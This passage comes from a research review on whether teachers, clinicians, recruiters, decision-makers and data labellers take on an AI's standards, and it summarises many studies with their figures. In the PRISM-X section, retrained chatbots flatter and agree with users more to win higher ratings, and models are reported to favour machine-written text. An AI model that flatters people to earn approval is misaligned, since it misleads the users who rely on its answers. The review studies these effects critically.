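The AI's accuracy varied between universities, even with the same prompts. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the AI put work in the right degree class 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. In May, the researchers suspected this was because Cambridge's marks covered a narrower range. They later attributed only 12% of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan to the mix of grades. The rest could come from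 the assignments, the students' writing or the way each university marks.

It is also unclear which features of writing a teacher would learn to value from an AI. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, nearly all of them linguistic, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. The human marks were reliably correlated with five of these features, and the average of three AI models' marks with 20. The difference fits the worry that an AI would teach people to value polish, but some of it may come from the averaging, which removes random variation and so makes correlations easier to detect. At Nottingham, the AI's marks were no more closely related to these features than the human marks were.

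Evidence conflicts on whether AI rewards essay length more than human graders do. The University of Cambridge lists length among the things the AI over-rewarded, but in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, length correlated more strongly with human scores (0.73) than with a typical model's scores (0.42). Teachers who grade like the people in that study might learn from an AI to care less about length. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether teachers adopt "the AI's standard" without specifying the model, the prompt, and whose work was graded.

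### Teaching assistants who could edit the AI

Teachers who use an AI for months can learn its tendencies and correct for them. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) followed 11 teaching assistants through a term of an introductory economics course with 354 students at the University of Michigan. Their system, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to check each essay against a list of points, such as whether the student had explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. It labelled each point as met or missing and drafted a comment. The assistants could reverse any label, and the comment box stayed empty until they added something.

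The teachers kept 88.7% of the AI's labels. Of the comments they sent to students, 51.3% were the AI's drafts and 22.2% were comments that instructors had written in earlier terms.

The assistants would often have reached the same conclusions as the AI on their own. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 60 essays by hand, and the AI agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgements. The assistants' agreement rate of 88.7% is only slightly higher. They may have let a few wrong labels through, but most of their agreement can be explained without assuming they deferred to the AI.

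The assistants reversed more than four labels per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer marking criteria. It can't reflect growing deference to the AI, because the two groups of assistants swapped between assignments, so different people used the AI each time.

The assistants told interviewers that the AI was stricter than they were, and several liked this. "I'd prefer them to be more strict," one said, because she might skip over a fault that the AI had wrongly passed. This reason for tolerating harsh AI grading differs from the one Goulas and colleagues propose, and it depends on the assistant checking each criticism. An unnecessary criticism also does a student little harm on a first draft, whereas in the Greek experiment the harsh score was the pupil's mark.

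Assistants also scored more consistently when they used the AI. Some said that disagreeing with it had made them reconsider what a criterion meant or notice that they had misread it. If they kept these new readings when marking without the AI, that would be carry-over, and probably a useful kind. But they were describing marking with the AI's labels visible, so their comments don't show whether the new readings lasted.

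### When teachers mark without the AI again

Because the groups swapped, about half of the assistants used FeedbackWriter on the first assignment and went without it on the second. Several wanted to keep writing comments the way the AI did, for example by asking a question that hinted at the answer, but they told Lu and colleagues that they didn't have time to do so regularly. Their comments were not as good as those of the assistants who had the AI for the second assignment.

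The number of comments followed a similar pattern. Assistants working without the AI wrote 6.6 comments per first draft on the first assignment, before any of them had used it in the trial, and 7.5 on the second, after all of them had. The assignments were different, so even this small rise may have had nothing to do with the AI.

These results concern how the assistants wrote feedback, not how strictly they judged. A change in strictness would also be hard to detect with this design, because everyone who marked the second assignment unaided had already used the AI, so there was nobody to compare them with on the same essays.

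Two more trials with teachers are listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publicly record their plans in advance, but neither seems to have published results. *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes a plan to have 3,000 teachers mark a real handwritten script. A third would work alone, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant set up to be either "fair" or "harsh". This should show how much a consistently harsh assistant lowers marks. But each teacher marks only one script, so the trial will again measure whether teachers follow the assistant, not whether they adopt its standards.

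The other trial could also provide a rough test of carry-over within a nine-minute survey, though its plan does not promise one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to give about 1,500 teachers several short pieces of work in random order. For each piece, the computer would decide at random whether the teacher saw no AI score, an AI score, or an AI score with a reason. Some teachers would therefore mark a piece alone just after seeing AI scores on others, and the researchers could compare them with teachers who marked the same piece first. This would work only if each teacher sees a mixture of the three conditions, and the plan is ambiguous on that point because it also mentions 500 teachers in each group.

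Students may also absorb an AI's standard, because they receive its comments. In the Michigan trial, students whose assistants had the AI wrote revised drafts that scored about five percentage points higher. But the scores came from the same GPT-4o system that had suggested the feedback, so the students may have written better essays or just learned to meet the criteria as that system applies them. On a later economics test, which people marked without knowing who had received which feedback, the two groups did about equally well.

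Neither measure shows how the students judge an essay. A student could follow the comments without coming to think that the changes made the essay better, which would be strategic adaptation. To find out whether the students' standards had changed, researchers would need to have them mark their own or each other's essays unaided.

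## Do professionals and other workers change what they look for?

The closest workplace case of carry-over comes from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner there, sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It often clears up without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of these children whom Rickard sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58% over three years. The hospital's researchers attribute the fall to her repeated exposure to an AI model that reads kidney ultrasounds, even though the model was not supposed to advise anyone.

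The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run an AI on real patients without letting its predictions affect their care. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues explain in *The silent trial* (2022) that a separate team recorded the model's predictions and kept them from the clinicians. But Rickard also oversaw the model, and SickKids says she gradually found she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. She had presumably seen some of its output, even if not as advice on a child she was treating.

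### Induced belief revision

The researchers call this effect *induced belief revision*. *When the Model Trains You*, the paper that reports the case, appeared in NEJM AI (Medical Xpress, 2024). SickKids describes a model-induced form, in which a clinician sees a model's inputs and outputs so often that she can anticipate its predictions on new cases. In a second, data-induced form, she develops an unconscious intuition from collecting and labelling data.

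Only the model-induced form is spillover. Someone who labels ultrasounds according to which children later had surgery is learning from the children's outcomes, and would learn the same thing if nobody built the model. SickKids mentions Rickard when it defines the data-induced form, so both forms may have contributed to her change in practice.

A person can also anticipate a model without agreeing with it. The fall in scans suggests that Rickard's own decisions changed, but it doesn't suggest that she used the model's standard to make them.

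Rickard could have learned different things from the model depending on which version she saw. When the silent trial began in August 2020, the model classified all 523 kidneys in the first set as obstructed, mainly because the new images were in a different file format from its training images. After the team fixed this and retrained it, the model flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys in a second set and 46% of the others, or about half of the 711 kidneys overall. Copying the first version would have led Rickard to order more scans, while copying the repaired one could have led her to order fewer. However, the model predicted which kidneys would need surgery, not which children needed a scan.

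### Was the change an improvement?

The scan exposes children to radiation and can involve a needle in a vein and a catheter in the bladder, so sparing a child who doesn't need it is a clear benefit. But the referral rate alone can't show whether Rickard had become better at telling which children needed it.

Suppose 10 out of 100 children have an obstruction, and Rickard originally scanned 80 children, including all 10. If she later scans 58 and still includes all 10, she has spared 22 children an unpleasant test without missing an obstruction. If the 58 include only seven of the children with an obstruction, she may just have raised her threshold for ordering a scan. The other three might still be found later, since these children usually have repeated ultrasounds, but their treatment could be delayed.

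SickKids calls Rickard's improved reading of ultrasounds a "direct result" of her exposure to the model, but one clinician with no comparison group can't establish that. She also gained three years of experience during that time, and she belonged to a team that hoped to reduce unnecessary scans. Her patients may have changed too. Kwong and colleagues found that the children in the first part of the silent trial were 35 weeks old on average, compared with 61 weeks in the data used to build the model, and they list the covid pandemic among the events that can alter who comes to a clinic. A colleague who treated similar children over the same three years, but never saw the model, would have made a useful comparison.

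Researchers use silent trials to see how a model performs before it influences anyone. If the model did cause the change, the clinicians in such a trial no longer represent ordinary care. A later trial that compared those clinicians with and without the AI would then underestimate its effect, because both groups would already have learned something from the model.

### Biased hiring advice

A recruiter's standard is harder to check against the truth than a nurse's, because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making the qualified candidates equally good. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men, two were men from one other racial group (black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. The four qualified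 candidates had similar CVs, so only their names and the student or cultural groups they belonged to signalled their race.

Participants did the task four times, with four minutes for each job. The first time, they had no AI advice. The other three times, they saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers generated all the recommendations. They based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such CVs, and reversed its direction for some participants. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

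Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model predicted they would pick two white candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
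| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people favoured each group about as often as it did. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Even when the bias was severe enough to be obvious, people followed the AI's recommendations about nine times out of ten for high-status jobs.

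If we estimated these people's weights from their choices, race would appear to count heavily, even though they may have given it no weight. Someone who accepts whichever candidates the AI recommends will reproduce its racial preference without sharing or even noticing it. Weights estimated while people can see the AI's advice therefore partly reflect the AI's preferences.

The equal CVs also made the AI's advice easy to follow. If two candidates seem equally good, it is reasonable to let the AI's recommendation break the tie, and in this experiment one broken tie was enough to give a group its majority. People might follow biased advice less when it means turning down a clearly better candidate.

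*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people working with AI "tend to adopt model biases as their own". The experiment doesn't show this, because participants always completed the only trial without AI first and never chose candidates unaided after seeing the biased advice.

Other researchers could look for signs that the bias carried over in the data Wilson and colleagues released. About two thirds of participants should have seen at least one biased set of recommendations before the balanced set. If the bias carried over, people choosing for high-status jobs should have leaned towards white candidates in the balanced trial when the earlier advice had favoured them, and away from them when it had favoured the other group. The 49% average can't show this, because it combines people who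 saw opposite biases. The test would be weak, because people had some advice in the balanced trial too, but it would take very little work.

The question matters because many employers rely on people to catch bias in AI tools. According to the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they didn't reject applicants without human review.

### Risk scores and the weight of risk

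The hiring tool recommended particular people, so participants could copy its choices. The algorithm in Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) gave the probability of a bad outcome but didn't recommend a decision, so people couldn't copy it as directly.

They recruited 2,140 people online, none of them chosen for expertise, and gave them one of two government tasks. Some decided whether to keep defendants in jail before trial, given the risk that they would fail to return to court or be arrested again. Others decided whether to approve home-improvement loans, given the risk that borrowers wouldn't repay them. Both tasks also involve considerations other than risk. Jailing a defendant takes away the liberty of someone who hasn't been convicted, and the loans are meant to help people on low incomes.

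A risk score can change a decision by changing how risky someone seems or how much that risk counts against them. To separate these effects, Green and Chen needed to know how risky people thought each case was. Asking the decision-makers would have made them think about risk, so the researchers had other participants estimate it and used the average. In both groups, some participants saw the score and others didn't.

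The researchers then estimated how the chance of a negative decision rose with perceived risk. In the equations below, risk is in units of ten percentage points, so a 30% risk counts as 3.

Jail, no score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × risk

Jail, with score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × risk

Loans, no score: log odds of rejection = −4.15 + 0.60 × risk

Loans, with score: log odds of rejection = −3.41 + 0.65 × risk

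For jail decisions, seeing the score increased the weight people put on risk from 0.60 to 0.87. The chance of being jailed fell from about 28% to 22% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and rose from about 70% to 79% for one with a perceived risk of 60%. For loans, the weight hardly changed, but people in effect applied a stricter threshold and were more willing to reject applicants at every level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 19% chance of rejection when people saw the score and a 9% chance when they didn't.

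These changes cancelled out much of the benefit of better information. The loan score made people's estimates of risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen calculated that the rejection rate should then have fallen from about 22% to 15%, but it was about 23%. In the jail task, they calculated that the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap in detention rates between black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

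Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the people making decisions used the score less than the people making predictions did. If the decision-makers had ignored it and kept their own higher estimates of risk, rejections would also have stayed about the same. The decision-makers would then look stricter only because Green and Chen had assigned them the lower estimates of the people making predictions. They didn't ignore the score completely, since their decisions responded somewhat to how far it shifted the estimates for each applicant.

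The jail result has a similar weakness. When people disagree about a defendant, their average estimate is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks. If the score brought their estimates closer together, the average would match each person's view better, and decisions would follow the average more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score just made people more confident in their estimates.

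Participants didn't seem to notice a change in their priorities. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, although their decisions appeared to depend more on risk. So asking reviewers whether a tool has changed their priorities may not reveal much.

Each participant either saw scores throughout or never saw them, so nobody was tested without the score after using it. The score may have changed how much weight they gave each factor only because they had a number for risk in front of them and none for liberty or need. The English teacher might similarly give polish more weight while her tool displays a polish score, then return to her old weights once the score is gone.

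### How do professionals respond?

Most people in these two experiments were not recruiters, judges or loan officers, and those who do such work every day may be more selective about which advice they follow. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A tool that advises on every case might therefore influence their judgement on only a few.

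Doctors can be sceptical of AI too. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of six imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated each patient's probability of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some were told that the result came from a dipstick, the standard urine test, and others that it came from an AI. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less for the AI, and about a third of them effectively ignored it.

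The AI and the dipstick each detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. If a doctor starts with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative result should lower it to 25%, so a negative result should change the estimate more. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, and so prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Like the radiologists who misread AI predictions, they also counted overlapping evidence twice.

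These doctors knew the dipstick from years of practice and were seeing the AI for the first time. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still discount the AI after a year of use, when carry-over would have had more time to develop.

Nurses and nursing students were easier to sway. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients, based on past records. Their performance, measured by how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases, was 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of more than 100% means they were more worried about the non-emergencies than the emergencies.

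The researchers say the AI appeared to change how the nurses think, not just save them effort. But the nurses made these errors while the predictions were on the screen. The errors are strong evidence that nurses follow bad advice, though they don't show whether the nurses would assess the next patient differently without the predictions.

### Losing skill without adopting a standard

People can also become worse at a job after using AI without having learned anything from it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised this concern about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, in some clinics with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share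 of patients afterwards.

The doctors may have found fewer adenomas without the AI because they had got used to it drawing their attention to growths and no longer searched as carefully. This is a more natural explanation than that they had adopted the AI's standard, because the AI flags growths readily and we would expect doctors who adopted its standard to find more adenomas. The result would resemble an omission error, except that the AI is absent and the doctors still behave as if it might alert them.

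But the detection rate leaves out false alarms, so we can't use it to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter threshold for calling a patch suspicious. Records of how often doctors removed tissue that turned out to be harmless would help, because a stricter threshold alone should have reduced those removals too.

The before-and-after design also has some of the same weaknesses as the SickKids case. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Comparing the clinics with others that hadn't introduced AI over the same period would help rule out changes that affected all the clinics. Clinics still have reason to check doctors' unaided performance if detection falls after AI arrives, because a missed adenoma can have serious consequences.

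### Working for an AI judge

Workers may also change what they do because an AI is going to judge them. This may be strategic adaptation rather than a change in their standards.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told about half that a graduate student would judge the captions and told the rest that ChatGPT would. Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned a dollar each time a caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture.

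| | Human judge expected | ChatGPT expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's score (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' score (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The researchers had both ChatGPT and people grade every caption. ChatGPT gave higher scores to the captions written for a human, while the human graders gave slightly higher scores to those written for ChatGPT.

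Almog and colleagues conclude that people write more but worse when they expect an AI judge. The "worse" part depends on comparing captions of the same length. In that comparison, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower scores to the captions written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But expecting an AI judge also made people write longer captions. If a longer caption is better because it describes more of the picture, adjusting for length removes part of what those workers did well. An employer who cares about the finished caption has less reason to worry than one who wants every sentence to be good.

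If the workers wrote more to get a higher score from ChatGPT, they misjudged how it scores length. An extra 100 characters added about half a point to ChatGPT's score but a full point to the human graders' score. Workers can therefore adapt to a standard they only imagine the AI has, and their employer might wrongly conclude that they learned it from the AI.

Workers judged by ChatGPT may also not have been trying to please it. Their extra pasting suggests that some put in less effort, or thought outside help, such as another AI, was more acceptable with ChatGPT as the judge. Captions with pasted text took much less time, and once the researchers accounted for pasting, the difference in time between the groups disappeared. Workers with a human judge also reported being happier about a high score (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09), so they may have cared more about doing well. If workers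 put in less effort because the judge was a machine, they neither adopted its standard nor adapted to it.

Job applicants have a stronger reason to guess which qualities an AI will favor. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (PNAS, 2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions. They did so because they assumed that an AI would give more weight to analysis.

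An applicant who does this may still value intuition in other people. Researchers could test whether her own standard had changed by asking her to choose between other applicants, with no AI involved. They could likewise ask the caption writers to judge other people's captions. If the writers wrote longer captions for ChatGPT but didn't prefer longer ones when judging others' work, they were probably adapting to ChatGPT.

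### When the reason has gone

Research on training AI suggests that behaviour people adopt for a machine can persist after they stop expecting to deal with it. Strategic adaptation to an evaluator should end at that point. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. The participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything.

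Participants who were told that their choices would teach an AI to play were more likely than the others to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued after learning that the AI was no longer being trained on their choices. Kool, a psychologist, described this as habit formation, because "the behavior continued even when it was not called for anymore."

The participants were responding to a purpose the researchers had given them, and no machine had judged anything, so this isn't spillover. But it makes a changed standard harder to test for. A teacher who matched her tool's marks to satisfy her head of department might continue out of habit once nobody was checking. On an unaided test, she would seem to have adopted the tool's standard, even if she would still defend her old marks when asked to explain them.

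The habit may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers didn't ask participants why they played as they did, and Kool suggested that the task may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. People may have found it easiest to keep rejecting offers after they had rejected several. Asking them to judge a split between two strangers would test whether they had come to expect more fairness in general or had only gotten used to rejecting low offers themselves.

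## Do people who label data or check AI output drift toward the AI's view?

The people who played the ultimatum game thought their choices would train an AI. Data labellers are paid to do this. They tag pictures, mark comments as abusive or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use these labels as training data, which a system learns to reproduce, and as a benchmark, which they compare the system's answers against to score it.

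Both uses depend on labels that reflect people's own judgement. But many labelling tools show an AI's suggestion first, to save time. If labellers accept the suggestions, or come to see cases as the AI does, the labels move closer to the answers of the system they are used to test. Experiments show that labellers often accept suggestions, but the main labelling studies have not measured whether they keep the AI's view once the suggestions stop.

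In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how raters' tastes shape a model. They retrained a small language model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people compared two retrained versions with the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the retrained versions, which gave longer opening answers (355 characters on average, compared with 306 for the original). These versions also flattered and agreed with people more, which tended to earn higher ratings. A change in raters' standards could therefore affect people who never used the AI that caused it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn of a loop in which biased AI output shapes human decisions and those decisions train the next model. Something similar happened in the face experiments, where the network learned a small bias from people and passed back a larger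 one.

### When the answer key moves

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much an answer key can change. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers discussed covid and vaccines, with 20 possible labels, such as "Getting back to normal" and "Basing decisions on data". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

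One group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw the labels GPT-4 had picked. The first saw them as a plain list, the second as a list described as coming from AI, and the third already highlighted on the form. The ranges in the table cover these three groups, and the single figures in the last column are for the plain-list group.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
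| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses labels in the answer key or adds labels that aren't in it. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the answer key changed. The change would also have led a health department to a different conclusion about vaccination, because "Basing decisions on data" went from the least common of three personal motives to tied for second.

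But the unaided answer key may have contained errors. People working alone agreed with each other only moderately, and some may have missed labels they would have accepted if someone had pointed them out. Community workers had already labelled quotes from these conversations, so comparing both groups' labels with theirs could help show whether the suggestions corrected people or misled them. Even if most of the changes were improvements, a score of 0.79 would be a poor measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 had helped write the answers it was scored against.

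Simple inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. Schroeder and colleagues included test questions on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, and people given suggestions failed them about as often as people without. But these questions were easy, so they would not show whether someone had thought carefully about a borderline case.

### Which AI errors do people catch?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task whose correct answers experts had already established. They had 2,784 people in the United States read ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a claim, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants said whether it was correct. (Scope 3 is a category of greenhouse gas emissions.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables.

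They randomly varied three conditions, which produced eight groups:

- Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to reject it.
- The AI's first three claims were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored everyone on the other seven tables, where four of the AI's claims were wrong and three were right.

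Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures, such as those with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope. But they caught only 31% of claims that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Adding more checkers would widen this gap. If five people checked each claim independently at these rates and the majority decided, they would catch 96% of the misspelt figures but only 18% of the claims that broke the rules. The dataset would look clean but keep most of the AI's mistakes about what to count, which are the ones that most resemble a standard. A model trained on the dataset would learn those mistakes.

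Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% doesn't isolate the AI's influence. Some participants might have misapplied the rules in the same way without the suggestions.

Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer of the AI's claims, so they missed more of its errors but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was slightly higher in this group (68%, compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues still present the drop in rejections as a loss of engagement. If the AI were usually right, wrongly rejecting its claims would matter more, so the typing requirement might help.

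Neither the bonus nor the first three claims had a clear effect. The second result counts against the idea that people stop checking a machine because it does well at first, although three claims may be too few to build much trust.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation, and the sceptics among them were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. But the AI was wrong on four of the seven scored tables, so rejecting every claim would have scored 57% and accepting every claim 43%. Sceptics also rejected more correct claims, which could have made them the less accurate group if the AI had been right more often.

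### Speed, consistency and careless errors

AI suggestions can save time, make labellers more consistent and catch things they overlook. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) offers some of the best evidence for these benefits. In the study, 18 volunteers marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style videos, named each event and said whether it was normal. Each volunteer labelled five videos with an AI's suggestions and five without.

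The suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. They also raised agreement between volunteers from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The volunteers became more consistent mainly about when events started and stopped. The variety of names they gave to events hardly changed, and they accepted only 24% of the suggestions without changes. This looks much less like copying than Schroeder's results do. However, the volunteers never deleted a suggested segment, so the AI may still have influenced what they treated as an event.

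The time saving depends on the task. Drawing the boundaries of an event by hand is slow, and a suggestion removes some of that work. Schroeder's annotators still had to read each excerpt, and those who saw suggestions took longer, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds for annotators who saw none.

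Other studies support the claim that assistance can prevent errors. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), an experiment with 54 people, those with a weaker form of AI assistance labelled more accurately than those with none. They often commented that the suggestions were helpful "when they were right". In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a language model found examples that human labellers had missed, such as a remark suggesting that the speaker was vegetarian. The labellers answered before seeing the model's answers, so the project could use the model to find omissions and still keep a record of people's unaided judgments.

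Consistency is harder to count as a benefit. Labellers who see the same suggestions will agree more even if the suggestions are wrong, and researchers commonly treat agreement as a sign that labels are reliable.

### Why independent judges matter

Suppose the English teacher and a colleague both mark an essay, and the school averages their marks. Neither is too generous or too harsh overall, but each makes errors, with a variance of σ² (the average squared distance from the right mark). The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their two marks then has this error variance:

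(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) ÷ 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

If their errors are uncorrelated, this is 0.5σ², so the colleague's mark removes half the error variance. If using the same tool has given their errors a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.8σ², and the colleague's mark removes only a fifth.

Adding markers can't make up for correlated errors. If each marker's error has variance σ² and any two markers' errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of the average of *n* markers is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*, which never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.6, the average of a hundred markers would be less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

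As the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.6, the average of the two teachers' marks becomes less accurate, but the school could easily think it had become more accurate because the teachers agree much more closely. The variance of the difference between their marks is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which falls from 2σ² to 0.8σ².

This assumes that the tool doesn't improve either teacher's marking. If it does, each teacher's error variance, σ², also falls, but in this example it would have to fall by more than 37.5% to outweigh the loss of independence. Averaging also can't remove an error that both teachers make on every essay. If the tool has led both of them to give one mark too many, their average will be one mark too high.

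A second AI may not be an independent check either. In Schroeder's experiment, the labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama model matched each other more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either set matched the unaided human labels (0.47 and 0.44). *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also found that language models' labels matched each other more closely than they matched people's.

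### When the suggestions stop

These labelling experiments measured whether annotators followed suggestions while they had them. Schroeder's annotators each worked in a single condition, and Beck's had suggestions for all ten tables, so neither study could test how people label after suggestions are taken away.

Gutiérrez and colleagues could look for carry-over in data they already have. Some volunteers worked with the AI first and others worked without it first, so the researchers could compare the two groups' unaided labels for the same videos. With 18 volunteers, this comparison could detect only a large effect.

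*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people after removing an AI assistant. Some of the improvement from using the AI remained, especially among less educated participants, who did modestly better in a follow-up exercise if they had used it. But the exercise came immediately afterwards and measured how well people performed, so it can't show whether they had adopted the AI's standard.

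Researchers who run such a test online also need to make sure that participants don't use AI during the unaided phase. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models for a paid summarising task. If labellers do the same, some supposedly human benchmarks already contain machine judgements, and a worker who secretly consults a chatbot could be mistaken for someone who has adopted its standard.

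### A taste for machine-written text

Labellers could pick up language models' preference for machine-written text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of texts describing the same thing, one by a person and one by a language model. The models chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. The table shows how often people and models chose the item when GPT-4 had written the description.

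| Text | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them as often as the models did. The difference suggests that quality alone doesn't explain the models' preference, at least for product descriptions. But only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, so the figures for people are rough.

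The models don't seem to favour their own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices and estimated that a model's preference for its own text added only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.) If models share a preference for model-written text, a labelling team can't remove its influence by switching models.

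The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Newer evidence that models have similar preferences includes a 2026 study cited by Żatuchin, which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules describing their preferences among web pages. That study concerned web content in general, not a preference for machine-written text.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored machine-written research papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched human-written ones. Human judges preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33%, but they saw only the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the machine-written paper. We would most expect people to disagree with the AI reviewers on those pairs, so the result is weak evidence about papers in general.

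### Do people share this taste?

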